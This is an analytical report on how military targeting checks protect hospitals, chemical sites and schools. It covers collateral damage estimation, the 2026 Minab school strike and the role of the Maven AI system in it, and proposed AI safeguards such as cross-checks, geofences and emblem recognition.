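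An honest notification can also cover too large an area. OCHA had notified the whole Nayrab camp as well as the UN buildings inside it, although a militia had a strong presence in the camp. The board recommended that aid groups notify only specific installations within a camp, which makes it harder for fighters to benefit from protection meant for others.

A valid cryptographic signature shows that an authority vouched for a hospital, but not that its roof is currently free of mortars. In a war between states, that authority will often be the enemy government, which an attacker has little reason to trust. Gisel responds that writing the digital emblem into the law of war would oblige states to suppress its misuse, as they must already do with the painted emblem.

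Just Security points out that false marking does not release an attacker from its own duties. This suggests that targeting software should respond to an emblem or a notification by stopping the process until a person has checked whether it is still accurate. A false emblem would then delay the attacker while someone looks at the building again, but that delay is worth accepting because the next emblem may be real.

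## How is a target checked before a strike?

Someone has to check each target against the no-strike lists, emblems and notifications that identify places to avoid. The American procedure has four main parts: vetting, validation, positive identification (confirming that the object in view is the intended target) and collateral damage estimation (predicting the harm to civilians nearby).

In an invented example, analysts believe that a warehouse on the edge of a city holds attack drones. A three-storey block of flats is 60 metres from the planned aim point, and a chlorine store is 400 metres away.

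The estimation method described here comes from the same 2015 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction as the no-strike rules. Defense Daily describes a later edition as classified, but the outline has not changed. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a July 2024 edition and still covers the same five levels.

### Vetting and validation

Vetting is optional. Under the Joint Chiefs' 2018 targeting doctrine, a commander requests it when a target seems at high risk of being mischaracterised or may also have a civilian use. The Joint Chiefs argue that vetting every target would overload the intelligence agencies and leave too few analysts for the riskiest targets. That is reasonable, but it relies on the commander to guess which records are wrong. The warehouse's record might look complete and consistent even though the drones left a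 year ago, and then nobody would have an obvious reason to request vetting. Even if the agencies raise doubts, the commander may still approve the strike.

Validation is required. A board or similar body checks that the target fits the commander's objectives and that a strike would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. It then adds the target to either the list of unrestricted targets or the restricted target list. The doctrine calls candidates at this stage "vetted", which is confusing because vetting is optional. The board relies on the target folder, so if the folder wrongly describes a furniture warehouse as a drone depot, the board may correctly judge that a drone depot is a lawful target and validate the warehouse by mistake.

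### Positive identification

Staff must positively identify a target while they develop it and again before they attack. Under the Joint Chiefs' rules, the analyst who estimates collateral damage only confirms that someone else has identified the target, and stops work if nobody has.

The accepted techniques for positive identification include visual recognition, electronic signals and systems that tell friend from foe. These suit a tank or an aircraft better than a warehouse. For a building, they may confirm only that the crew is looking at the one in the target folder, which is little evidence of what is inside. Positive identification in this narrow sense would not have prevented the Belgrade embassy bombing, because the bombs hit the building that planners had chosen.

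### Five levels of estimation

The estimate uses a distance called the collateral effects radius. It combines the reach of a weapon's blast or fragments with the errors in the weapon's landing point and the target's recorded position. Analysts combine the two errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. For example, if 90% of bombs land within 8 metres of the aim point, and the target's true position is within 6 metres of the recorded one 90% of the time, the total error is 10 metres.

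Analysts draw this radius around the aim point or the target's outline and look for civilian objects inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they can usually stop. If they find one, the estimate is "high" and they go to the next level, which typically has a smaller radius but more restrictions on the weapon.

| Level | What analysts ask | What they need | What sends the target further |
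|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is anything civilian or hazardous within reach of any conventional weapon? | Target outline, recent images, no-strike list, one very large radius | A civilian object or toxic hazard inside the radius, or civilian use of the target itself |
| 2 | Would it be enough to use only precision-guided weapons? | The largest radius for any such weapon | A civilian object inside the radius |
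| 3 | Would a particular warhead and fuze be enough? | The radius for that combination | A building inside the radius; an outdoor site such as a market requires level 5 |
| 4 | If civilians are indoors, would their buildings withstand the blast? | Building types, and normally a bomb that explodes underground or inside the target | A building inside the radius |
| 5 | How many civilians would be killed or injured? | Floor area, and the number of people present by day and night | An estimate above the set limit, which goes to a higher authority |

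The radii in this example are invented because the real ones are in restricted tables. The radius is 600 metres at level 1 and 450 metres at level 2, and both include the flats and the chlorine store. At level 3 the planners choose a 500-pound guided bomb with a delayed fuze, and the radius falls to 200 metres. The chlorine store is now outside the radius, but the flats are still inside. They are also inside the level 4 radius of 80 metres, so the analyst has to estimate casualties.

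The level 5 formula is:

casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000 square feet) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor for people indoors is 1 if any of their building lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building only reaches the outer half. The analyst judges that the radius covers 20% of the flats' 15,000 square feet of floor space, or 3,000 square feet. At night there are five people per 1,000 square feet, so the estimate is 3 × 5 × 0.25 = 3.75, rounded up to four. By day there are two people per 1,000 square feet, which gives 1.5, rounded up to two. If the limit is three, the analyst marks the target "low" with the restriction "day attack only". So a "low" estimate at this level can still mean that the attacker expects to kill or injure civilians.

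Planners can also reduce the risk by moving the aim point or changing the direction of attack. Most fragments fly forward, so a bomb flying parallel to the chlorine store or away from it is safer than one flying towards it. However, a recommended direction is optional for guided bombs.

### What changes when chlorine is nearby

At level 1, the Joint Chiefs require a separate check for anything that could release a chemical, biological or radioactive cloud. Their examples include nuclear power plants, refineries, paper mills, and sites that make or store fertiliser or pesticides. The check covers more than the codes used to draft the no-strike list, which leave out chemical plants. Analysts must also search the images for civilian objects missing from the list. They could therefore catch a chlorine store that the list had missed, if they can tell what the building is.

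What happens next depends on where the hazard is:

- If the target itself could release a cloud, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency must model it and the analyst must make a level 5 casualty estimate.
- If the hazard is near the target and planners cannot keep the weapon's effects away from it, the same two steps are compulsory.
- If planners can keep the effects away from a nearby hazard, modelling is optional. The analyst must still put a warning box on the graphic that goes to the commander.

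The warehouse falls under the last rule, because the chosen bomb's radius is 200 metres and the chlorine is 400 metres away. The commander would see a warning, but perhaps no estimate of how many people a chlorine cloud could kill. If the commander asks for a model, the casualties it predicts appear in a note but are not added to the total. The same rule could apply to a target 350 metres from a reactor, which is how far from the Bushehr reactor a projectile landed in March 2026.

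The rule makes sense if the bomb works, since modelling every distant tank would take time that analysts could spend on more likely dangers, but it is much less convincing if the bomb goes astray. Suppose the bomb has a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting the chlorine store, and the resulting cloud would kill 400 people. This adds an average of only 0.2 deaths to the strike, fewer than the expected casualties in the flats. But all of that risk comes from one rare disaster, which a commander may want to consider separately from the average.

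It is also unclear how well the ordinary radii protect a tank. At the first three levels, the radius marks where a standing, unprotected person has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Level 4 concerns blast damage to buildings, and the published text gives no threshold for puncturing a tank of liquefied gas. A large tank is easier to hit than a person, although its steel wall may stop a fragment that would wound someone.

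When modelling is required, planners tell the agency what the hazard is and which weapon they plan to use. A useful forecast also needs the amount of chlorine and the weather, both of which may change before the strike. Analysts follow a parallel procedure for longer-lasting harm, in which the National Center for Medical Intelligence assesses contamination of air, food, water and soil, and the Naval Oceanographic Office assesses flooding.

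### Who must approve the strike

The rank needed to approve a strike with a low estimate varies because each operation's rules of engagement set it. Under the 2015 instruction, a level 5 estimate above the casualty limit needed approval from the defence secretary or the president, unless they had delegated that power. A target may also be referred to them because of a toxic hazard, even when the estimate is low, but the instruction does not automatically require this for every strike near a chlorine store.

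The Pentagon removed the fixed casualty limit from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. The Joint Chiefs now refer a target upward if the expected harm exceeds the regional command's criteria for sensitive targets, and say that a casualty figure alone will not decide the matter. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without such a limit nothing forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its estimation process is rigorous and regularly updated. Holewinski has a point about the flats, but restoring the limit would make little difference to the chlorine, because the casualty estimate leaves out the people it might harm.

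### What the estimate leaves out

The method assumes that the target folder identifies the target correctly. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs acknowledge that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. Even a perfect estimate for a drone depot would be useless to a commander if the building were a clinic, because the formula would count the people in nearby flats but treat everyone in the clinic as part of the target.

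It also assumes that analysts know what is nearby. The Joint Chiefs call level 1 the most important and complex step because all the later levels use the information gathered there. If the analyst mistakes the chlorine store for an ordinary warehouse, only the warning box disappears from the example, and every distance and casualty figure stays the same.

Images used for the estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander grants a waiver because intelligence shows no sign of change. The Joint Chiefs had the same limits in 2009. But under the 2015 text, the rule does not set a standard for updating intelligence databases. An analyst could therefore pair a ten-year-old description of a building with a photograph taken last week. A recent photograph might show a new fence, but probably not whether a tank was full.

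The method does not account for secondary explosions, which the Joint Chiefs say nobody can consistently predict. This is a serious gap in the warehouse example, because drones may be stored with their warheads. The chlorine could be well outside the bomb's radius but within reach of debris from an exploding stockpile. Commanders are supposed to consider this risk, but they get no numerical estimate of it.

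The estimate also assumes that the weapon works as designed, so it does not account for a bomb that loses its guidance. It leaves out passers-by whose presence analysts cannot predict, and it may understate the danger on flat, open ground. Strikes with aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres do not require this kind of estimate. Those guns include the largest on the AC-130, the type of gunship that fired on the Kunduz hospital.

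The loss of a vital service is even harder to fit into the formula. If a strike on a substation cuts the power to a hospital ten kilometres away, the casualty estimate leaves out the patients because they are outside any radius it uses. The Joint Chiefs ask planners to identify indirect effects in a separate step, but the published doctrine gives no method for estimating the deaths those effects would cause.

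Software can quickly draw the radii and multiply the floor areas, and it could search recent images for tanks missing from the database. But its results depend on the data, as do those of an automatic no-strike check.

### When there is less time

Suppose a drone crew sees a lorry being loaded at the warehouse and expects it to leave in ten minutes. The Joint Chiefs still require validation, a check against the no-strike list and an estimate of collateral damage. Their list of what staff should produce before an urgent strike also includes an estimate for chemical, biological or radioactive targets. On paper, the main change is that staff do this work faster, often doing several steps at once. One armed aircraft may find, identify and attack the target with a much shorter approval process.

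The estimate can be much rougher in an urgent strike. An air controller, a forward observer or the aircrew may make it, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a field estimate and describe it as a "degraded mode" that can increase the risk. At least one person in the approval chain should be a certified analyst, and somebody should record the estimate for later review.

Field estimates normally cannot use level 4. In the example, the flats are inside the level 3 radius, so the controller would probably have to choose a smaller weapon, wait for the lorry to drive away from the flats or pass the case to a formal analyst. This restriction helps protect the flats but does little to protect the chlorine store, which a controller watching the lorry may not recognise and a hurried database search may miss.

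The Joint Chiefs also say that the method should not be the sole reason for delaying fire on a lawful target. Self-defence remains an exception, and in a major campaign a commander may accept more risk to civilians to hit weapons of mass destruction quickly. Accepting that risk could be especially dangerous at a chemical site.

### Allied procedures

France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), published the main principles of a French method for estimating collateral damage. It presents the method as a tool to support decisions rather than a set of restrictions, much as the Americans do with theirs. According to the Joint Targeting School, France's national targeting centre, military schools in Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, and a NATO centre in Britain all use the American course. The course takes about 40 hours, and students must score at least 80% on both a practical and a written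 exam.

A shared method helps allies compare estimates, but they still disagree on some basic terms. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a capability to create an effect. The United States reserves the right to use its narrower definition, under which a target must perform a function for the adversary.

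If an American analyst and a French one use the same rules and the same record of what is nearby, their agreement is weak evidence that a strike is safe, because any gap in the method affects both of their checks. The same was true of agreement among the databases before the Belgrade bombing.

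## Why did the checks fail at the Minab school?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. There is more public evidence about this strike than about any other failure of target checks in a campaign run with AI. But the Pentagon has not released its inquiry, and nearly everything known about the causes comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN, the Los Angeles Times and the Associated Press.

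### From naval base to school

The building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, so American records were right at first to classify it as military. Sources differ slightly on when that changed. According to an article posted by Palestina Komitee, satellite images show that the building was separate from the base by 2016 at the latest. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, dates the finished walls and separate entrances to 2017 or earlier. It also describes a 2018 satellite image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

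In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database.

In the last days of February 2026, the US military received an order for an extensive assault on Iran and had to finalise more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours. Databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed those warnings and approved the strikes, according to sources quoted in Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

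The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* gives the fullest account of the day. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 on a clear Saturday morning, a school day in Iran. When the news reached Minab, school staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools were closing nationwide. Some pupils were still waiting when the missiles hit. One father had taken his son to the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving the school.

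The strikes hit at least five buildings in the compound. A UN fact-finding mission counted two cruise missile hits on the school, but the Associated Press could not verify the number.

The missiles were aimed at the school building itself. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a New York Times report that US Central Command (CENTCOM) fired on coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database, which still listed the school as part of the Guard compound. The UN mission also rejected the idea that the school was hit by accident during an attack on the base next door. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission concluded the United States "intentionally targeted" the building, meaning that planners chose it as an aim point, not that they knew children were inside. The mission's report cites civil society groups that considered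 failed verification, including outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation.

### Who counted the dead

Early figures varied widely because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, and nobody published a list of names for months. The most useful later counts come from Minab's prosecutor, reported by Crust News, and from Airwars, which spent months matching names to open sources. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN mission's figure as 157, while YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) gives it as at least 156.

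| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, by that evening | at least 108 | not given |
| Iranian state media, in the following days | 168 | not given |
| Iranian state media, as reported by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor, final count | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, from names | 157, possibly up to 168 | 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |

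A toll of about 157, including around 120 children, looks reliable. The figure of 168 children is probably a mix-up, since state media first used 168 for all the dead. Iran's government had an interest in a high number and made "168" a national symbol, which makes its own prosecutor's later, lower figure more credible. The prosecutor and Airwars also agree that 26 of the dead were school staff. Airwars puts the injured at between 95 and 111.

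### How a correct observation got lost

The official target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), run by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the Los Angeles Times investigation. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the MIDB.

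The 2019 note could reach a planner only if somebody found it in one system and typed the correction into another. Nobody did, although staff reviewed the building several times. A US official told the Associated Press that too few people across the staffs and agencies knew of the analyst's discovery, and that the people who develop targets did not know the building was a school.

The DIA is working on replacing MIDB with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which should automate much of the updating but is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, more than five years before the strike. Stale entries were not limited to Iran, as some target data was 10 or 20 years old during the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s.

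MARS might have saved the school, but only if the analyst's tool had fed into it. Without that link, it would have held the same false entry. Connected systems can also hold conflicting entries, so somebody has to decide which one planners should trust. The safest rule is to suspend a target whenever any source records a civilian use, until a person has resolved the conflict. This would delay strikes on some targets that turn out to be military, but that seems a minor drawback when the targets are buildings, which cannot move.

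Newer pictures alone might not have helped. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the walls had gone up and a year after a satellite had photographed the playground markings. Planners may therefore have had a picture of a school all along, labelled as a naval facility. Nobody checked the picture to see whether the label was still correct.

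### Why the other checks did not catch it

Several of the standard checks relied on the same incorrect record. The first draft of a no-strike list comes from a search by function code, which would have missed a school coded as military. Target validation would also have passed the building, because the folder described a naval facility. The Belgrade embassy bombing involved the same kind of common-cause failure.

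Other organisations are supposed to fill gaps in the no-strike list by nominating sites. But Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people inside the Pentagon knew the lists were out of date. The center had been updating them until staff cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stopped the work.

Other checks did not depend on the false record, and any of them could have stopped the strike. One is target vetting, which is optional. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip that step for first-day strikes. If CENTCOM skipped it, the mistake was making it optional. The more worrying possibility is that analysts vetted the building and still passed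 it as a naval facility, which would mean the check is much weaker than it sounds.

Reviewers normally recheck targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti's sources thought that people with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the Minab target unless they compared old and new images. But Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings, and an ordinary internet search might have found it too.

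Another check, the collateral damage estimate, requires images no more than 90 days old, so an analyst who followed that rule should have had a recent picture of the schoolyard. Nobody has publicly explained what happened at this step.

Two of CNN's sources attributed the decision to bypass the warnings to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and said it contributed directly to the strike. If so, the commanders accepted a risk they had been told about, as well as being misled by a false record. The UN mission likewise described the failure as "beyond mere negligence", a finding the State Department rejected as not credible.

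Commanders could argue that a general warning is hard to act on. If half the records for Iran carried one, heeding them all would have halved the target list in the opening hours of the campaign, when an enemy's forces are easiest to find in their bases. The number of records with warnings is not public. Even so, staff could have struck the flagged sites that had recent confirmation and left the others for a few days.

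Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. A long decline in expertise would explain why several reviews of the same building produced no correction, but not why anyone would ignore a warning.

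### Did AI cause the strike?

People suspected AI within days, and in March Democracy Now! reported that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role. Early reports then blamed people instead. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said human analysts had missed the changes at the site or failed to enter them in the database. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* added that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not been decisive in choosing the target.

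In September, Bloomberg published a different account, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said military records still labelled the school as a Guard facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some CENTCOM staff trusted those recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Some staff had expected Maven to flag the outdated intelligence on Minab, but it did not.

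The investigators named "overreliance" on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. The claim in the title of Erfan's summary that the Pentagon "blames AI" goes well beyond that. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* more cautiously describes the targeting system as "reportedly implicated".

Palantir disclaims responsibility for the data and for finding flaws in it, and told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The disclaimer is fair about who maintains MIDB, because Maven cannot correct the official databases. It is less persuasive about software that recommends buildings for attack rather than only displaying records, because a busy officer may reasonably assume that a recommendation has passed some test. Palantir has since helped to add features that re-check the intelligence behind a target. Erfan treats this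 as a tacit admission, but a company can fix a weakness after an accident it did not cause.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right. Pentagon officials also stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, and Bloomberg never claimed that the software had ordered the attack. But it is unclear whether the people who approved the target still checked it properly after Maven recommended it.

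The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Everyone agrees that the false record was older than Maven and that people had failed to correct it. Albergotti's argument that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake is about a system that could compare old and new images or search the web. Bloomberg's sources describe the system CENTCOM actually had, which worked from the record. An AI system that made those checks might have saved the school, even though the one in use helped to destroy it.

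Bloomberg's report and CNN's are in some tension, because if the databases already carried warnings, it is unclear why anyone would have waited for Maven to raise one. The warnings may have concerned the age of the data in general, while staff expected Maven to find specific contradictions, such as a playground at a site listed as a naval facility. Commanders may also have overridden the warnings while junior staff never saw them. Neither explanation has been publicly confirmed.

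All the sources have a stake in where the blame falls. Officers under investigation benefit if it falls partly on the software, Palantir benefits if it falls on the data, and supporters of military AI would rather it fell on the analysts. Bloomberg's sources deserve somewhat more weight than the early ones because they had seen the review, but they are also anonymous, and the review is still secret.

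On this evidence, AI very probably passed on an error it did not create, and may have weakened the checks that should have caught it. It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The Belgrade bombing shows that planners can make the same kind of mistake with paper maps. Without Maven, the school would probably still have been on a list of military sites, but the list for the first day would have been shorter, and people would have spent more time on each entry.

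### An inquiry that nobody outside has read

After a strike, military analysts assess the damage in up to three phases. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. For the Minab strike, staff finished both within a week, and the results were strong evidence that the United States was responsible.

In the third phase, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered that review by early July, which CNN's sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike. One source alleged that leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment of the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted the president. A US official said instead that a separate investigation, led by an officer from outside CENTCOM, was meant to replace the third phase and that the two could not run at the same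 time, but the first source disagreed.

That officer submitted findings to CENTCOM in April. The command kept them, and the same official said it needed to investigate further because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. On 23 October the Pentagon still had no release date, and it appears not to have published the report since.

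The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, came closest when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. President Trump first blamed Iran, later said that mistakes happen in war, and at the end of June said, "I don't think it was us." By contrast, after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and explained its actions within a month.

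The delay also affects safety. According to CNN's sources, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. Outsiders could settle much of the argument if they knew whether anyone vetted the target, how many other records carried the same warning, and what Maven displayed about the building when staff approved it.

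### What carries over to reactors, chemical stores and hospitals

The exact mistake made at Minab is unlikely at a nuclear power station, because a station keeps the same function for decades and a ten-year-old record of its name and location will usually still be right. Errors about nearby buildings are the greater danger. The Minab school shared an outer wall with a military base, and the record was wrong about where the base ended. A similar error about a building just outside a reactor's fence could lead a planner to approve a strike that endangers the plant, even if the reactor's own record is correct.

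A large hospital is also more like a reactor than like the school, because it is on every map. But a new clinic may occupy a former office or barracks, and the database may list only the earlier use. The Minab school's record was still wrong after about ten years, even though its playground was visible from space and it appeared in business listings. A clinic that opened last month has had far less time to appear in any source. Bryant's remark about outdated no-strike lists applies here too, because those lists are meant to cover hospitals as well as schools.

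Chemical stores are even harder to identify. The school's appearance changed when its use did, so a close look could have revealed the difference, but a warehouse that begins to store chlorine may not change at all. Business listings might provide a useful clue by naming a chemical company, but they wouldn't show what is in the building that week.

Of the failures at Minab, bypassing warnings may be the one that applies most widely, because a commander who is short of time can override a warning about any kind of site. A reactor would probably get more thought, since its name alone signals danger and a strike near it may need higher-level approval. A clinic or chemical store that the database lists as a military building would get no such attention, because the commander would see it as just another old record in a long list.

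## Can AI recognise a protected site and hold fire?

In the Minab case, planners may have had a picture of a school filed under the name of a naval facility, and nobody compared the picture with the label. Software can make that comparison for every target on a list. Engineers can also build limits into the weapon by storing forbidden zones in its computer or adding a program that checks for a red cross in the last seconds of flight. Little public evidence shows how well these safeguards work, and the few published recognition figures concern military equipment more than hospitals or chemical stores.

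### Checking the target list against other sources

An automatic cross-check looks up a target's coordinates in sources outside the official database, such as a commercial map, a business directory or a list of hospitals. The program converts each label to a common set of categories, because a map may have the Persian word for "clinic" where the database has a five-digit code. If the database lists a naval facility and the map shows a primary school, the program flags the mismatch and a person looks into it.

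Two sources rarely place a building at the same point, so the program needs a tolerance. If it searches only within 10 metres, it will miss a school whose map pin sits at the gate. At 200 metres it will flag every barracks with a school across the road, and reviewers who see hundreds of such flags may start dismissing them. Comparing building outlines instead of points would help, although public maps often lack outlines. The program also needs a separate result for buildings that no outside source mentions, because finding no conflict in those cases doesn't confirm anything.

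Software can also compare a recent image of a target with one taken when an analyst wrote the target's record, and it could do so for every target rather than only those where a person notices something odd.

A cross-check at Minab would have had plenty of public information to use. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The Decoder reports that some targeting experts now hope automatic comparison with services like Google Maps will flag such anomalies for human reviewers.

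After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review may have missed". According to Torpey, they have reportedly caught some anomalies already. This is encouraging, but nobody has published how many they caught, how many were real mistakes, or what they missed. It is also unclear whether the features consult outside sources or only reread the military's own files. At Minab, a program that reread only the target database would have found the same false entry, because the analyst's 2019 note was in a separate tool.

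Palantir has a commercial reason to advertise its new focus on civilian protection, which TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. That is a reason to want independent figures on the features, though it doesn't make them less useful.

The Decoder also describes a Pentagon initiative on AI agents as a step towards automatic cross-checks, but the connection looks weak. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) describes the tools, called Agent Network, as software that continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders. The same scanning could search for contradictions in target records. But the announced purpose is to produce options faster, and a working cross-check will sometimes remove some of them.

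The value of checking targets against public records of sensitive sites depends on which records exist. Nuclear reactors are easy to check because the IAEA publishes databases of the world's power and research reactors. In the European Union, operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances must register the sites with the authorities and give the public basic information. A program that consulted those records could find a chlorine store that a military database listed as a warehouse. Many countries have no comparable public register, and a newly opened clinic may not be on any map.

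Public data can also be false, either by mistake or because one side has edited a map to make a base look like a hospital. Targeting staff can limit the harm by letting outside data pause a strike but never justify one. A false "hospital" label would then delay a strike, but staff could not approve one because a map wrongly labelled a site "barracks". The pause helps only if somebody has time to check the data, and Torpey reports that CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one.

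### Forbidden zones loaded into a weapon

Maven's map already marks no-strike zones and friendly forces with blue outlines, and potential targets with yellow boxes, according to Tom's Hardware. The outlines show planners where the zones are but don't prevent a strike. A geofence, by contrast, is a boundary stored in the drone's or missile's own computer, which restricts where the weapon can go or strike.

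For years the Chinese manufacturer DJI sold drones with geofences that prevented them from taking off near major airports unless the owner obtained permission to unlock them. In January 2025 the company replaced most of those blocks in the United States with warnings that the operator can dismiss. The people who control a weapon's software could likewise remove its geofence.

Before launch, staff load the outlines of forbidden areas. During the flight, the weapon's computer repeatedly estimates where the weapon is, works out where it would strike and adds a margin for error. If the resulting area overlaps a forbidden one, the computer does not arm the warhead or steers the weapon away. A missile that turns away from a hospital over a crowded city will still come down, so planners would have to choose an empty field or a stretch of water for it in advance.

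A geofence can also work the other way round, by marking the only area where a weapon may attack. Operators can set Britain's Brimstone missile to search for vehicles only within a chosen area and to destroy itself if it finds none. This protects every site outside the area, including those nobody listed. The ICRC and the UN's experts have proposed limits on area for autonomous weapons that would rely on the same idea. Sites inside the permitted area would still need their own forbidden zones.

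Either kind of geofence fails if the weapon's position is wrong. Most weapons that need an exact position use satellite navigation, whose signals are faint by the time they reach the ground. Jamming drowns out these signals, and deception replaces them with false ones. Motion sensors can estimate how far a weapon has moved since its last reliable position, but small errors build up. Suppose the error grows by 2% of the distance flown (an invented rate) and a hospital has a forbidden zone 300 metres wide on every side. After 15 kilometres without satellites, the error would be 300 metres, so a drone could be over the hospital while its computer places it outside the zone.

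Designers could widen the margin around a protected site as uncertainty about the weapon's position grows, or keep the warhead unarmed once that uncertainty passes a limit. Either measure would make a hospital safer, but it would also make the weapon less useful wherever the enemy is jamming and give the enemy another reason to jam. Commanders would probably want a way to turn the limit off. Some drones can find their position without satellites by matching the camera's view with stored images of the ground, but this is harder at night, under snow, or in a city that bombing has changed.

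Jamming is one of the main reasons drone makers add onboard targeting software, which can finish an attack after the operator loses contact. So the drones that most need a geofence may often have the least reliable position data.

A geofence also repeats any mistakes in the list of sites it is built from, so it would not have protected the Minab school. For a nuclear plant, the zone's boundary matters as much as whether the plant is listed. A zone drawn tightly around the reactor buildings would leave out the electrical equipment outside the inner perimeter, where the drone hit Barakah in May 2026. If a weapon can no longer steer, a geofence can at most keep the warhead from arming, and the falling missile could still puncture an ammonia tank.

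Armed forces publish little about the geofences in their weapons. There seems to be no public record of how often one has stopped a strike, so the case for them rests on how they should work.

### A weapon that looks for a red cross

Two Australian researchers, Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, proposed a weapon that aborts its attack when it recognises a protected person or object. A person chooses the target as usual. As the weapon approaches, software searches the camera's view for a small set of things that the law forbids attacking, such as a building with a red cross or people who are surrendering. If it finds one, the weapon turns away or disables itself.

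Scholz and Galliott call this "minimally just" AI, in contrast to a "maximally just" machine, which would have to judge whether an attack was permissible by weighing military advantage, civilian harm and much else. The minimal version only has to recognise some clear cases of what is forbidden. It cannot pick a target, so it can only reduce the number of attacks. They argue that a blanket ban on AI in weapons would rule out this kind of device too.

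The distinction between AI that holds fire and AI that selects targets is useful, and it addresses the objection of people who oppose any AI in a weapon because they don't want machines deciding whom to kill. But with different training, the same camera and software could search for targets instead. A ban that allowed the first use and prohibited the second would be hard to verify from outside the weapon.

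False emblems would also be a problem. Soldiers who recognise one can seek approval for an attack, but with the proposed weapon they would need a way to override its block on firing. If the override is easy, crews may use it whenever the weapon blocks an attack, including when the block is correct. If only a distant senior officer can authorise it, soldiers under fire may prefer a weapon without the feature. A workable compromise might be to allow an override only before launch and record who authorised it and why.

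Time is another difficulty. A subsonic cruise missile covers about 250 metres a second. If its camera can first make out a painted emblem from one kilometre away, the software has four seconds to recognise it and turn the missile towards somewhere safer. The idea is better suited to a slow drone that can circle, which has much longer, and is no use for a bomb without a camera.

The software would miss many sites because they display an aid group's own logo or, like schools and chemical stores, have no sign comparable to the red cross. A safeguard that saves some hospitals is still better than none, as supporters can fairly argue, provided people don't relax the other checks because they expect the weapon to catch mistakes, as some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected of Maven.

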